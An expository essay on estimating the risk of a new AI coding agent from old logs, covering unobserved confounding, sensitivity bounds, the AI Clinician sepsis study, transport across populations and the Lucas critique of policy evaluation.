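Hidden causes are easier to rule out for software than for people. If an agent chooses its commands using only a known input and random numbers, and the logs keep the whole input, no hidden factor can have influenced its choices. If a person must approve the commands, factors missing from the logs can influence which ones run. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians act on what they see and on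 conversations that never reach the electronic record. It adds that even automated policies at technology firms often depend on features that nobody logs.

Sometimes the logs contain the confounder but the new policy will not have access to it. This can happen when a law forbids a deployed system to use a sensitive attribute. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. Deleting the confounder's column from the logs would leave the evaluation confounded, even though the new policy can't use that column. Kim and colleagues keep the confounder in the denominator of the importance weight, which describes the old policy, and leave it out of the numerator, which describes the new one.

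Suppose the new agent writes in 40 per cent of sessions and can't see the backups. A logged write has a weight of 0.4/0.18, or 2.2, if the database had a backup, and 0.4/0.02, or 20, if it did not. The weighted harms total 440 in 10,000 sessions, which gives the correct rate of 4.4 per cent. Without the backup column, every write has a weight of 4 and the estimate is 1.2 per cent.

The same logs can show what the agent loses by not seeing the variable. Kim and colleagues use one part of the data to find two good policies, one with the variable and one without it, and the other part to estimate the difference in performance, with a confidence interval. In the database example, there is a strong argument for letting the agent see the backups, because it could then restrict its writes to protected databases and cut the harm per write from 11 to 1 per cent.

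### Randomising some actions

If a coin flip determines whether a write goes ahead, the backup can't have influenced the decision. Randomizing even a small share of sessions gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, and the company doesn't need to list what the operators knew. But a hundred random writes would cause about eleven losses on live databases, compared with the three the company expected from the logs.

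Random assignment must also determine which action is taken. An operator who overrides the assignment for databases known to be unprotected reintroduces confounding. Kallus and Zhou mention that non-compliance and patient dropout can confound even randomised medical trials.

### Instruments

When nobody can randomise the action, something else may have varied it at random. An instrument is a variable that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a rota randomly assigns sessions to lenient or strict operators, and the lenient ones allow more writes. Dividing the difference in harm between the two groups of sessions by the difference in writes gives the harm caused by each extra write.

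However, this estimate measures the harm from the extra writes that lenient operators allow, which may not resemble the writes the new agent would make. Suppose lenient operators allow 26 per cent of writes on databases with a backup and strict operators allow 10 per cent, while both allow 2 per cent on databases without one. The average rates are still 18 per cent with a backup and 2 per cent without. All the extra writes now go to databases with a backup, so the instrument gives a risk of 1 per cent. That is correct for those writes, but it is even further from the new agent's risk than the estimate from the raw logs.

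*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general obstacle to using instruments. An instrument with two values usually identifies the effect only for cases whose action it changes, and nobody can pick out those cases in a new sample. A different instrument would change the action in different cases. The paper adds that a credible instrument is often hard to find.

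### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden one. Suppose the monthly invoice lists a backup service for 90 per cent of the databases that have a working backup and for 20 per cent of those that don't. If the analyst assumes the invoice is accurate and adjusts for it, the estimated harm per write rises from 3 to 5.5 per cent, which is only half the true figure.

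If an audit has established those error rates, the analyst can undo the errors exactly. Let x be the share of all sessions that contain a write to a protected database. Writes make up 10 per cent of sessions, and writes with a backup on the invoice make up 8.3 per cent, so

0.9x + 0.2 × (0.10 − x) = 0.083

and x is 0.09, as in the first table. The same calculation for harmful writes and for sessions as a whole recovers the 11 per cent. It would fail if the invoice listed backups equally often for both kinds of database, because x would then drop out of the equation. It also assumes that the invoice's errors have nothing to do with who gets a write or which writes go wrong.

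Without an audit, an analyst can sometimes use two proxies for the hidden cause, known as negative controls. One does not affect the outcome, and the other is not affected by the action. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses such variables to estimate bridge functions, which are formulas in the recorded proxies whose averages stand in for the missing adjustment. The method needs a completeness condition, a general version of the requirement that the invoice differ between the two kinds of database.

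Liao and colleagues also set out the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a do-operator. The rules let an analyst drop an observation, replace an action with an observation or drop an action, depending on which variables are independent in a diagram of causes and effects. If repeated use of the rules removes every do, the analyst can in principle answer the question from the data. If the backup is hidden and there is no usable instrument or proxy, the analyst can't do this and can only give a range.

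### A range for the risk

Sensitivity bounds start from an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor influenced the old policy. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, states this in terms of odds. Let e(s) be the old policy's rate of taking the action given the recorded situation, and e(s, u) its rate given the hidden factor as well. The model assumes that, for some Γ of at least 1,

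1/Γ ≤ [e(s, u) / (1 − e(s, u))] ÷ [e(s) / (1 − e(s))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the database example, the operators allowed 10 per cent of writes, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Γ is 2, the odds for a given value of the hidden factor could have been as low as 1 to 18 or as high as 2 to 9, so the operators could have allowed anywhere from 5.3 to 18.2 per cent of writes at that value.

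The largest risk compatible with the logs depends on how many sessions each logged write represents, which is 1/e(s, u). When e(s) is 0.1, this number lies between 1 + 9/Γ and 1 + 9Γ, or between 5.5 and 19 for Γ = 2. It must average 10, because the 1,000 writes represent 10,000 sessions. The risk is largest when each of the 30 harmful writes represents 19 sessions, or 570 in all, which gives an upper bound of 5.7 per cent. The other 970 writes then represent about 9.7 sessions each, which is within the limits.

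The bound is sharp, meaning that no smaller number would be valid. The middle row of the table of three processes describes operators who satisfy the model at Γ = 2, produce exactly these logs and have a true risk of 5.7 per cent. As long as harm is rare, the calculation reduces to

upper bound = logged harm per write × [e + Γ × (1 − e)]

where e is the logged write rate. Replacing Γ with 1/Γ gives the lower bound.

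| Γ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 5.44 | 0.8% | 15% |
| No limit | 0.3% | 90.3% |

The actual operators do not satisfy the model at Γ = 2. They allowed 2 per cent of writes on unprotected databases, which is odds of 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 9, a factor of 5.44. At Γ = 5.44 the upper bound is 15 per cent, and the true risk of 11 per cent is within the range. The bound is higher than the true risk because it counts all 30 harmful writes as having happened on unprotected databases, when nine of them hadn't. An analyst who chose Γ = 2 as a cautious guess would have reported a worst case of about half the true risk.

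The bound in the last row requires no assumptions about the operators. It uses the logged harm rate for the 10 per cent of sessions with a write and treats a write as harmful in every other session. A bound of 90.3 per cent gives almost no information about the risk, but such bounds can still be used to rank actions, because they favour actions that the old policy took often and that went well. Li and colleagues use the same worst case at every step of their robust learning method, which consistently beat standard deep Q-learning across twelve Atari games with parts of the screen masked.

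These bounds also have to allow for sampling error, especially when the log shows no harm. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the marginal sensitivity model amounts to reweighting the logged outcomes within limits. If a hundred logged writes caused no harm, reweighting them gives an upper bound of zero at every finite Γ. The analyst should instead start from a harm rate of 3 per cent, which a hundred harmless writes can't rule out. At Γ = 2, that rises to 5.7 per cent if the write rate is again 10 per cent.

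### Choosing Γ

The three processes with identical logs need values of 1, 2 and 5.44, so the analyst has to choose the value using outside knowledge, however much data the logs contain. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who made the decisions, such as the doctors. For the databases, an analyst could ask the operators how often they refused a write because of something that isn't in the logs.

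A common check compares the hidden factor with recorded ones. The analyst leaves out each recorded variable in turn, sees how much the estimated odds of the action change, and considers whether anything unrecorded could matter as much. Kallus and Zhou did this for a study of hormone therapy and found that most variables changed the odds by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. The comparison fails if the unrecorded factor mattered more than all the recorded ones, which could easily happen with the databases. If the logs record the time of day and table size, but the operators cared mainly about backups, the check might give a Γ of 1.2 when the right value is 5.44.

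Jin and colleagues add a check for cases where an instrument is available. In a study of a job-training programme, they used the lottery that decided eligibility as the instrument, which gave them a separate range for the programme's effect. They then increased their sensitivity parameter until the lower bound from the sensitivity analysis was no higher than the lower bound from the lottery.

The company can also work backwards from the decision by finding the value of Γ at which the bound crosses a limit that matters, which Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. If the company accepts harm from up to 5 per cent of writes, the bound crosses that limit at Γ = 1.74. The question is then whether operators who allowed 10 per cent of writes overall might have allowed fewer than 6 per cent, or more than 16 per cent, of some kind of write that the logs don't distinguish. The operators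 did, so the company should not rely on the 3 per cent figure.

Values of Γ from different papers may not be comparable. Namkoong and colleagues follow Rosenbaum's older model, which compares the odds under any two values of the hidden factor instead of comparing each with the average. On that scale, Γ for the database operators is 10.8.

### Choosing a policy by its worst case

A developer can also use the bounds to select a new policy. Kallus and Zhou compare each candidate with a baseline, such as current medical practice, and choose the one whose largest possible loss relative to the baseline is smallest. The baseline is itself a candidate, with zero loss, so the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, if Γ is large enough.

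They tested this on a well-known medical reversal. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone therapy side by side. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped the treatment early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the data did not capture.

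Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and scored them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment that they varied to represent its other benefits. At a bonus of 0.93, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. With a much larger bonus, the robust method treated too few women and the standard one did better. Although the blood pressures were real, the bonus determined how much there was to gain, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about hormone therapy.

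More recent work makes the bounds tighter. According to *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Kallus and Zhou's method searches over all weights that stay within the limits and average 1 across the sample. The true weights must also average 1 within each recorded situation, so this search allows some impossible combinations. The two requirements are the same in the database example because it has only one recorded situation. With many situations, the looser bound leads to overly conservative policies, according to Jin and colleagues. They derive a formula for the sharp bound and combine it with standard machine-learning tools.

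In the job-training study, a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more confounding, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but low previous earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while theirs favoured children from poorer families with less-educated mothers. They note that this matches the programme's purpose, which is reassuring but isn't evidence that those children would benefit most.

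### When the hidden factor acts at every step

Small biases multiply when a hidden factor can influence every decision in a sequence. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss determines whether an episode ends well and the actions have no effect. The old policy chooses between two actions at each step, and the hidden result of the toss influences its choice. With Γ = 2 on their scale, the probability of the first action is 59 per cent in good episodes and 41 per cent in bad ones. Choosing the first action ten times in a row is therefore 32 times as likely in a good episode as in a bad one. As a result, off-policy evaluation estimates that always taking the first action succeeds 97 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

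The bounds also widen as a hidden factor influences more writes. Suppose operators allowed each write one time in ten, and sessions with several risky writes ended in loss 3 per cent of the time. At Γ = 2 in the marginal model, if a hidden factor influenced one write, the true risk could be as high as 5.7 per cent. The limit rises to 39 per cent if the factor influenced four writes and to 98 per cent if it influenced ten, which leaves too wide a range to support a decision.

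Useful bounds for long sequences therefore need some restriction on when or how the hidden factor acts. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one decision, at a known step. This is reasonable when an expert makes an initial judgement and staff then follow a protocol. Their method can't handle the optimisation problem that arises when the hidden factor affects even a few decisions.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of an endless process but assume that past actions do not affect the hidden factor. That factor can be a fixed trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, or something drawn anew at each step. Without this assumption, they say, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely conservative when the process never ends. The state of a backup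 meets the assumption if it is fixed in advance, but not if an agent's earlier writes can fill the disk and stop the backup job.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues used hospital records to train a system that recommends these doses. They trained it on about 17,000 cases and tested it on about 79,000 others, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*. Overall, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received.

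The paper reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The news article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* went further, stating that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. But the system did not treat any patients in the study. The researchers used records of what doctors had done, so every comparison depended on off-policy evaluation or on patients who happened to get similar doses.

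Even if the treatment has no effect, hidden severity can produce both the finding about matching doses and the related one, cited in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, that outcomes were worse the further a dose was from the recommendation. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of mild and severe cases look the same in the records. Ten per cent of the mild cases die and 40 per cent of the severe ones, whatever the dose. Doctors at the bedside can tell them apart, and they give a high dose of fluid to 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones. If a system always recommends a low dose, mortality will be 16 per cent among patients who got the recommended dose and 34 per cent among the rest.

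This can't be the whole explanation for the system's advice. Doctors also tend to give vasopressors to the sickest patients, which should make those drugs look harmful, but the system recommended more of them. Hidden severity might have distorted the two recommendations to different degrees, or other factors might have influenced the advice, and the records can't show which.

Some of the people involved knew about the general problem. Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, a senior author of the sepsis study, also co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) with Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) cites that group's work for the point that confounding can affect reinforcement learning. After Jeter and colleagues published criticism of the sepsis study, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded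 with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

The 2021 review also describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who used a simulator of sepsis patients and hid two variables, glucose level and diabetes, from the learning algorithm. Both importance weighting and a learned dynamics model gave optimistic estimates for the new policy, but it performed badly when they ran it in the simulator. The simulator is much simpler than a hospital, but it let them check the estimates against the policy's true outcome, which hospital records don't allow.

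Poor coverage adds to the problem. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients, so the records of those who died get weights close to zero, and most of the deaths barely affect the policy's score. A dangerous policy can therefore score extremely well. Doctors leave these patients untreated mainly when a family decides to stop treatment, and that decision is a confounder because it usually follows from a poor prognosis. The developers of the AI Clinician excluded patients whose records showed that treatment had been withdrawn. Liao and colleagues warn that policies learned without such care may reproduce this pattern and give unsafe advice.

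Sensitivity bounds can help with a narrower question about sepsis. Namkoong and colleagues used them to study whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may influence the doctor's choice. They assumed that the care team followed standard protocols afterwards. In Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with at most five decisions per patient, they set the true confounding at Γ = 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75.

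Their method can also expose a false conclusion. In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism where the true Γ was 2, standard off-policy evaluation rated the worse of two treatment plans higher. The bounds showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage.

Neither result makes the evaluation of the AI Clinician reliable. Doctors set doses of fluids and vasopressors repeatedly, and each time they can see things about the patient that aren't in the records. The confounding may therefore affect every decision, and when it does, the bounds become too wide to use.

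### Moving to a new population

The AI Clinician's 79,000 test cases came from a separate set of patients. Success on a second data set is good evidence that a result isn't a statistical fluke, but weak evidence against confounding, because doctors in both places probably respond to the same unrecorded signs. In the database example, logs from a second company whose operators also favour protected databases would give the same 3 per cent.

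Even after an analyst has dealt with the confounding, a result from one population may not apply to another. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the second company's databases have backups. An agent that ignores backups would then cause harm with 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 21%, or 17 per cent, of its writes. A randomised trial at the first company would have given 11 per cent, which is correct for that company but too low for the second. If the first company recorded which databases had backups, an analyst can take the separate risks, 1 per cent with a backup and 21 per cent without, and weight them by the second company's proportions. Causal researchers call this transport. It requires that, once the analyst accounts for the recorded variables, any remaining differences between the companies don't affect the outcome of a write.

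Liao and colleagues combine transport with instruments, negative controls and proxies when no single data set is enough. One source might contain a usable proxy for the hidden factor, while another resembles the population where the new policy will run. Their method determines which pieces can come from which source, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value given the remaining statistical uncertainty. For single decisions and simple linear models, the gap between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records.

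The researchers tested the method in numerical experiments, where they knew the causal diagram because they wrote it. In practice, the analyst has to draw the diagram and mark accurately where the populations differ. If the second company's backups take longer to restore and the diagram leaves that out, the 21 per cent figure may carry over correctly while the 1 per cent figure does not.

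## Deciding which relations survive a change of policy

With good coverage and complete records, an analyst can learn how the world responded to the old policy. It may respond differently to the new one, because people can change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Suppose 2 per cent of the old agent's risky commands were wrong and reviewers caught 90 per cent of those, so 0.2 per cent of risky commands did damage. A new agent gets only 0.5 per cent wrong. An analyst who assumes that reviewers will still catch 90 per cent of the mistakes predicts a damage rate of 0.05 per cent, a quarter of the old rate. But reviewers who see one mistake in 200 commands instead of one in 50 may stop looking closely. If they catch only half the mistakes, the damage rate is 0.25 per cent, which is higher than the old rate even though the new agent makes fewer mistakes.

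The old logs could be complete and free of confounding and still not show this. Economists call the general argument the Lucas critique.

### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was writing about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models implied that a country could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Economic theory suggested that it couldn't, and Lucas argued that the fault lay in how economists used the models. They described the economy with an equation of this form:

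y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government sets and other outside forces, and e is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that people spend. The economist estimates θ from past data, feeds in a different path for x and compares the results. Running a new agent through a dynamics model fitted to old logs is the same procedure.

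Lucas asks where θ comes from. It summarises the decisions of households and firms, which he assumes are the best they can make in their circumstances. Nearly all such decisions depend on the future. A household can't decide how much to save without some view of its later income, and a firm can't decide whether to buy a machine without some view of later taxes. These views depend in turn on how the government behaves. If λ stands for the government's rule for setting x, then θ is a function of λ:

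y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

A new policy therefore changes both x and θ, but the simulation changes only x. Keeping θ fixed means assuming that people still expect the old policy after it has ended.

Lucas's argument holds even if the economist knows the old value of θ exactly, because he compares the true θ before the policy change with the true θ after it. Data from one policy give the value of θ(λ) only under that policy, and the economist needs its value under the new one.

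The argument assumes that people know what the policy is. When a government openly adopts a new rule, Lucas thinks there is some hope of forecasting how people will respond. When it makes a string of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern slowly, and their response is unpredictable. He concludes that policy makers who want to forecast people's response must tell them what the policy is.

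### Why accurate forecasts are weak evidence

The models Lucas criticised forecast well over short periods, and he expected them to improve. If the parameters θ were fixed, this accuracy would also be good evidence for the models' policy advice. But the forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, although a fixed θ would mean that those data could sharpen their estimates. They often re-estimated their equations, and after a run of errors in one direction they shifted the forecast by the average error.

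These habits make sense if θ drifts. Lucas borrows a model from Cooley and Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. If the typical step is 0.01, the uncertainty about θ is 0.01 after one quarter and 0.1 after 100 quarters, and it keeps growing. A forecaster who refits every quarter will do well, but a simulation of the distant future will be almost uninformative.

The same could happen to a company that refits its risk model every week. As reviewers' attention slowly declined, each refit would adjust for it, and the model would keep looking accurate. That record would show that weekly refitting works, but not what will happen in the week a new agent arrives.

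Lucas argues that some policies change θ immediately, so the old model can stop being useful even for the first few months. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people cut their saving more than their spending, so the share of after-tax income that they spend rises at once.

### How much of a pay rise do people spend?

Lucas's consumption example shows how large the error can be. Consumers spend a fraction k of their permanent income, which is the steady income with the same discounted value as the income they expect. Actual income has a lasting part, which drifts up and down at random, and a transitory part, which lasts one period. Consumers see only the total, so when it rises, they have to guess how much of the rise will last.

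John Muth had worked out the best guess, which is a weighted average of past incomes with each weight smaller than the one after it by a factor w:

w = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4)

Here r is the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones. (Lucas writes λ for this factor, although later in the paper λ is the policy.) If β is the discount factor, one more unit of current income raises spending by

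k(1 − β) + kβ(1 − w) = k(1 − βw)

The first term comes from the extra income itself and the second from the higher forecast of future income. With k = 0.9 and β = 0.95:

| Variance of lasting shocks relative to transitory ones | w | Spending per extra unit of income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| One hundredth | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The consumers have the same preferences in every row. They spend less in the last row because a rise in income there is almost certainly a fluke.

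Now suppose the economy starts in the first row and the government introduces random payments and levies that average zero but make the transitory variance a hundred times as large. An economist using the old equation expects people to spend 57 per cent of each payment when it arrives, but once they understand the policy they spend 13 per cent. The forecast of average spending is still right. However, the old equation overstates the variance that the payments add to spending by a factor of about eight. (Lucas's text has a slip here. It states that more transitory variance lowers w, but by his own formula it raises w. What falls is 1 − w, the weight on the latest income, and his argument is unaffected.)

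The old equation can also predict too small an effect. Suppose the government in the last row's economy announces a permanent payment of 1,000 per period. Consumers immediately spend 900 more. The old equation predicts an increase of 126 in the first period and only about 585 in the tenth, because it responds to each payment as if it were probably temporary. Its prediction eventually reaches 900 if the payment stays constant, but it never catches up with the true effect if the payment grows. With growth of 2 per cent a period, even the equation from the first row never predicts more than about 61 per cent of the true effect.

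Lucas's figures for investment are similarly large. A tax credit for buying machinery makes firms invest more, and if they expect it to end soon, they also bring forward purchases planned for later. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, a credit that firms expect to vanish the next year has about seven times the effect of one they expect to last. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the factor is about 4.5, though Lucas adds that realistic delays in investment would reduce it. An estimate that treats every tax change as permanent would miss how much the effect depends on how long firms expect the credit to last.

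The most famous case is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when their own price rises relative to others, but they can't immediately tell whether all prices have risen, so unexpected inflation raises output. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds half a per cent to output, and people expect 2 per cent inflation. Inflation of 4 per cent then raises output by 1 per cent, but the gain disappears once people expect 4 per cent. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show a reliable relation between inflation and output. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the belief that governments could exploit this relation a classic example of the fallacy.

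### Structural and reduced-form relations

In economics, reduced-form estimation measures how observed quantities move together without modelling why. Structural estimation fits a model of the mechanism, with parameters that are meant to stay the same when the policy changes. In the consumption example, the 0.57 is a reduced-form relation, while k and β are structural parameters. An economist who knows k and β, and can work out r under the new policy, can calculate the 0.13 before the policy begins.

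The terms come from algebra. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Wold starts from the structural form, a set of equations that jointly determine several quantities. Solving them so that each quantity depends only on things settled beforehand gives the reduced form. In the opening example, "one risky command in 500 does damage" is the reduced form. The structural form has one equation for the agent's errors and another for how often reviewers catch them, which may depend on the errors.

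In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage points out that a structural model is only as good as its assumptions. A parameter may change with the policy even if the modeler calls it structural. Whether such models have predicted well is a separate question.

The idea is older than Lucas, who wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. In *Interview with James Heckman*, Heckman credits the early work to Ragnar Frisch in 1938, Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and 1944, and Jacob Marschak in 1953. Frisch called a relation or parameter autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l’analyse econometrique*, the record of a conference discussion, compares this with Tjalling Koopmans's version, in which a relation is autonomous if one can move it from one model to another.

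Haavelmo's example was a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure very precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator and use this to hold a chosen speed. But the relation may fail as soon as any part of the engine changes, so it has little autonomy. The laws of combustion and friction have much more. The title of Bjerkholt (2010), *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, comes from an exchange between Haavelmo and Marschak in 1943. A weather forecaster can rely on patterns that hold while nobody interferes, but an engineer has to know what will happen when somebody changes a part.

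Autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on the policy change, so we can't say whether a parameter is structural until we specify the change. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) gives conditions under which a regression is structural for changes in one of its variables but not for changes in another. Lucas's consumption equation also survives some changes but not others. A policy that doubled both the lasting and the transitory variance would leave r, and therefore the 0.57, unchanged. And although k is structural in his example, a new state pension might change it by reducing how much people need to save.

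Marschak concluded in 1953 that a narrow question may need only part of the structure. If a company plans to run the same agent with the same reviewers on twice as many similar databases, and each reviewer's workload stays the same, the old damage rate of 0.2 per cent is enough. If it plans to abolish review, it needs to know the agent's error rate and the effects of a wrong command, but it can ignore how reviewers behave. It needs to know how reviewers behave only if they will stay and their circumstances will change.

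### Sorting the relations around a coding agent

For each relation in a risk model, an analyst can ask whether it depends on anyone's decisions and, if so, whether the new agent changes something that those people take into account. For the agent with access to a live database, the answers might look like this:

| Relation | Who decides | Likely to stay fixed under a new agent? |
|---|---|---|
| What a command does to the database | Nobody, until someone changes the software | Yes |
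| Which tasks users bring | Users, according to what they think the agent can do | For a short time |
| How often reviewers catch a bad command | Reviewers, according to how often they expect one | Probably not |
| How often attackers target the agent | Attackers, according to what they could gain | No, if the agent has wider access |

A command to delete a volume has the same effect whichever agent sends it, provided the volume is in the same state. Old logs are good evidence of that effect, subject to coverage and confounding. But people can change the database's settings. A hosting company that sees agents deleting live data may add a confirmation step, which would make the same command less dangerous than the logs suggest.

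User requests depend partly on the agent's reputation. Someone who used the old agent to draft a database query may ask the new one to run it, which is riskier. If the logs label both tasks "database work", reweighting the logs by task type will not correct for this change, because it happens within a type.

Reviewers deciding how carefully to read a command are the closest match to Lucas's consumers. They have more reason to read carefully when the command is more likely to be wrong, just as consumers have more reason to spend a pay rise when it is more likely to last. The evidence on Claude Code is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Users with more experience of the agent approved its actions automatically in a larger share of sessions. They may have learned that the agent was reliable, or people who trusted it from the start may have used it more.

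Attackers are the hardest group to judge from logs. A year without attacks may mean only that the old agent had nothing worth stealing. If the new agent holds credentials for live databases, attackers have more reason to hide malicious instructions in a file it will read. Users and reviewers may respond to the new agent in ways that raise or lower the risk, but attackers look for its weaknesses, so their response will nearly always raise it.

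An analyst can keep the estimates for the mechanics and replace the others with assumptions about the response or a formal model of it. Assuming a range of responses is often enough. In the opening example, the new agent is safer than the old one if reviewers catch more than 60 per cent of its mistakes. The company can then judge whether the catch rate could plausibly fall from 90 to 60 per cent, which is easier than estimating the exact rate.

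### Where the critique has no force

The critique doesn't apply to a relation that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. The loss of Ariane 5, for example, was purely a failure of coverage. Nobody had adapted their behavior, and a test on the new trajectory would have revealed the error.

Running a new agent on a copy of the database is a good way to learn what its commands do, but it reveals little about how reviewers will behave, because they know that nothing on the copy matters.

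The critique also has little force when people don't notice a policy change or when the change is too small to affect what they do. McKay and Wolf (2023) write in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that Leeper and Zha argued in 2003 that economists can reasonably ignore changes in expectations if departures from the usual policy are small enough.

Even when people do respond, the effect may be modest. Lucas concludes that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of these models, but this doesn't establish how large the change will be. In the consumption table, doubling the transitory variance lowers the response from 0.57 to 0.47, so the old equation is about a fifth too high, which might be acceptable for a rough budget forecast. The hundredfold increase in variance makes it four and a half times too high.

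### Learning about a new rule from surprises under the old one

McKay and Wolf show that in some circumstances data from an old rule are enough to evaluate a new one without a structural model, because policy makers sometimes depart from their own rule. Lucas's argument seems to leave only structural models, since we can't learn θ under a new rule from data generated under the old one, but it doesn't account for these departures.

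Economists call such a departure a policy shock. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates by more than its usual response to inflation, and economists can estimate the effects. In 1995 Sims and Zha proposed using these estimates to imitate a different rule by adding, in each period, whatever shock makes the interest rate follow the new rule. The weakness of this method is that people in it never learn that the rule has changed. They expect the old rule to return in the next period, so they are surprised every time.

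McKay and Wolf add news shocks, which are announcements today of a departure that will happen later. The economist applies all the shocks at the start, choosing them so that the new rule holds in the present and people also expect it to hold in the future. Under two conditions, the result is exactly what would happen under the new rule:

- People respond to the policy only through the present and expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. If they expect a rate of 3 per cent next year, it doesn't matter to them whether a rule or a one-off decision produces it.
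- The rest of the economy responds linearly, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect, a cut is the mirror image of a rise, and the effects are the same in a boom as in a slump.

Wolf, in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, calls the condition about the policy instrument "instrument sufficiency". The economist needs to know the effects of enough different shocks to reproduce the instrument's whole path, but doesn't need to know the equations of the economy or even the old rule.

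Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, give a small model for checking this by hand. Inflation equals 0.99 times the inflation expected next period, minus the interest rate, plus a cost shock, with all quantities measured as departures from their normal levels. The shock is 1 in this period and the next, then 0. Under the old rule, the central bank sets the interest rate at 1.1 times inflation. What would inflation be if the bank left the rate alone?

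| | Inflation now | Inflation next period |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Rate held constant by a new surprise each period | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Rate held constant by a surprise and an announcement | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Rate held constant by a new rule | 1.99 | 1.00 |

If the bank surprises people each period, they still expect it to return to its old rule. They therefore expect inflation of 0.48 next period, and current inflation is 0.99 × 0.48 + 1, or 1.47. Under a real change of rule, they expect inflation of 1, so current inflation is 1.99. To reproduce the effect of a real change, the economist combines an immediate surprise cut of 2.19 points with an announcement of a 1.1-point cut next period, which cancel the rises that the old rule would have required.

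A company could try something similar with its reviewers. It could vary the share of risky commands they see, sometimes without warning and sometimes after announcing a change for the coming quarter, and measure how many planted errors they catch. Instrument sufficiency would hold if the reviewers responded only to the commands they see and expect. It would fail if the words "more capable model" in an announcement made them relax even though the commands were the same. Linearity is also doubtful, because attention may hold steady for a while and then drop sharply.

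### How far the result reaches

McKay and Wolf note that, although many standard models of the business cycle satisfy their conditions, instrument sufficiency fails when the central bank knows things that the public doesn't. People then try to infer what the bank knows from the interest rate, and what they can infer depends on the policy rule. They add that linearity restricts the method to changes in how policy responds to ups and downs in the economy. The method is unlikely to work for a change in the inflation target, which would move the economy's long-run position. The result therefore doesn't overcome Lucas's objection to a permanent rise in inflation.

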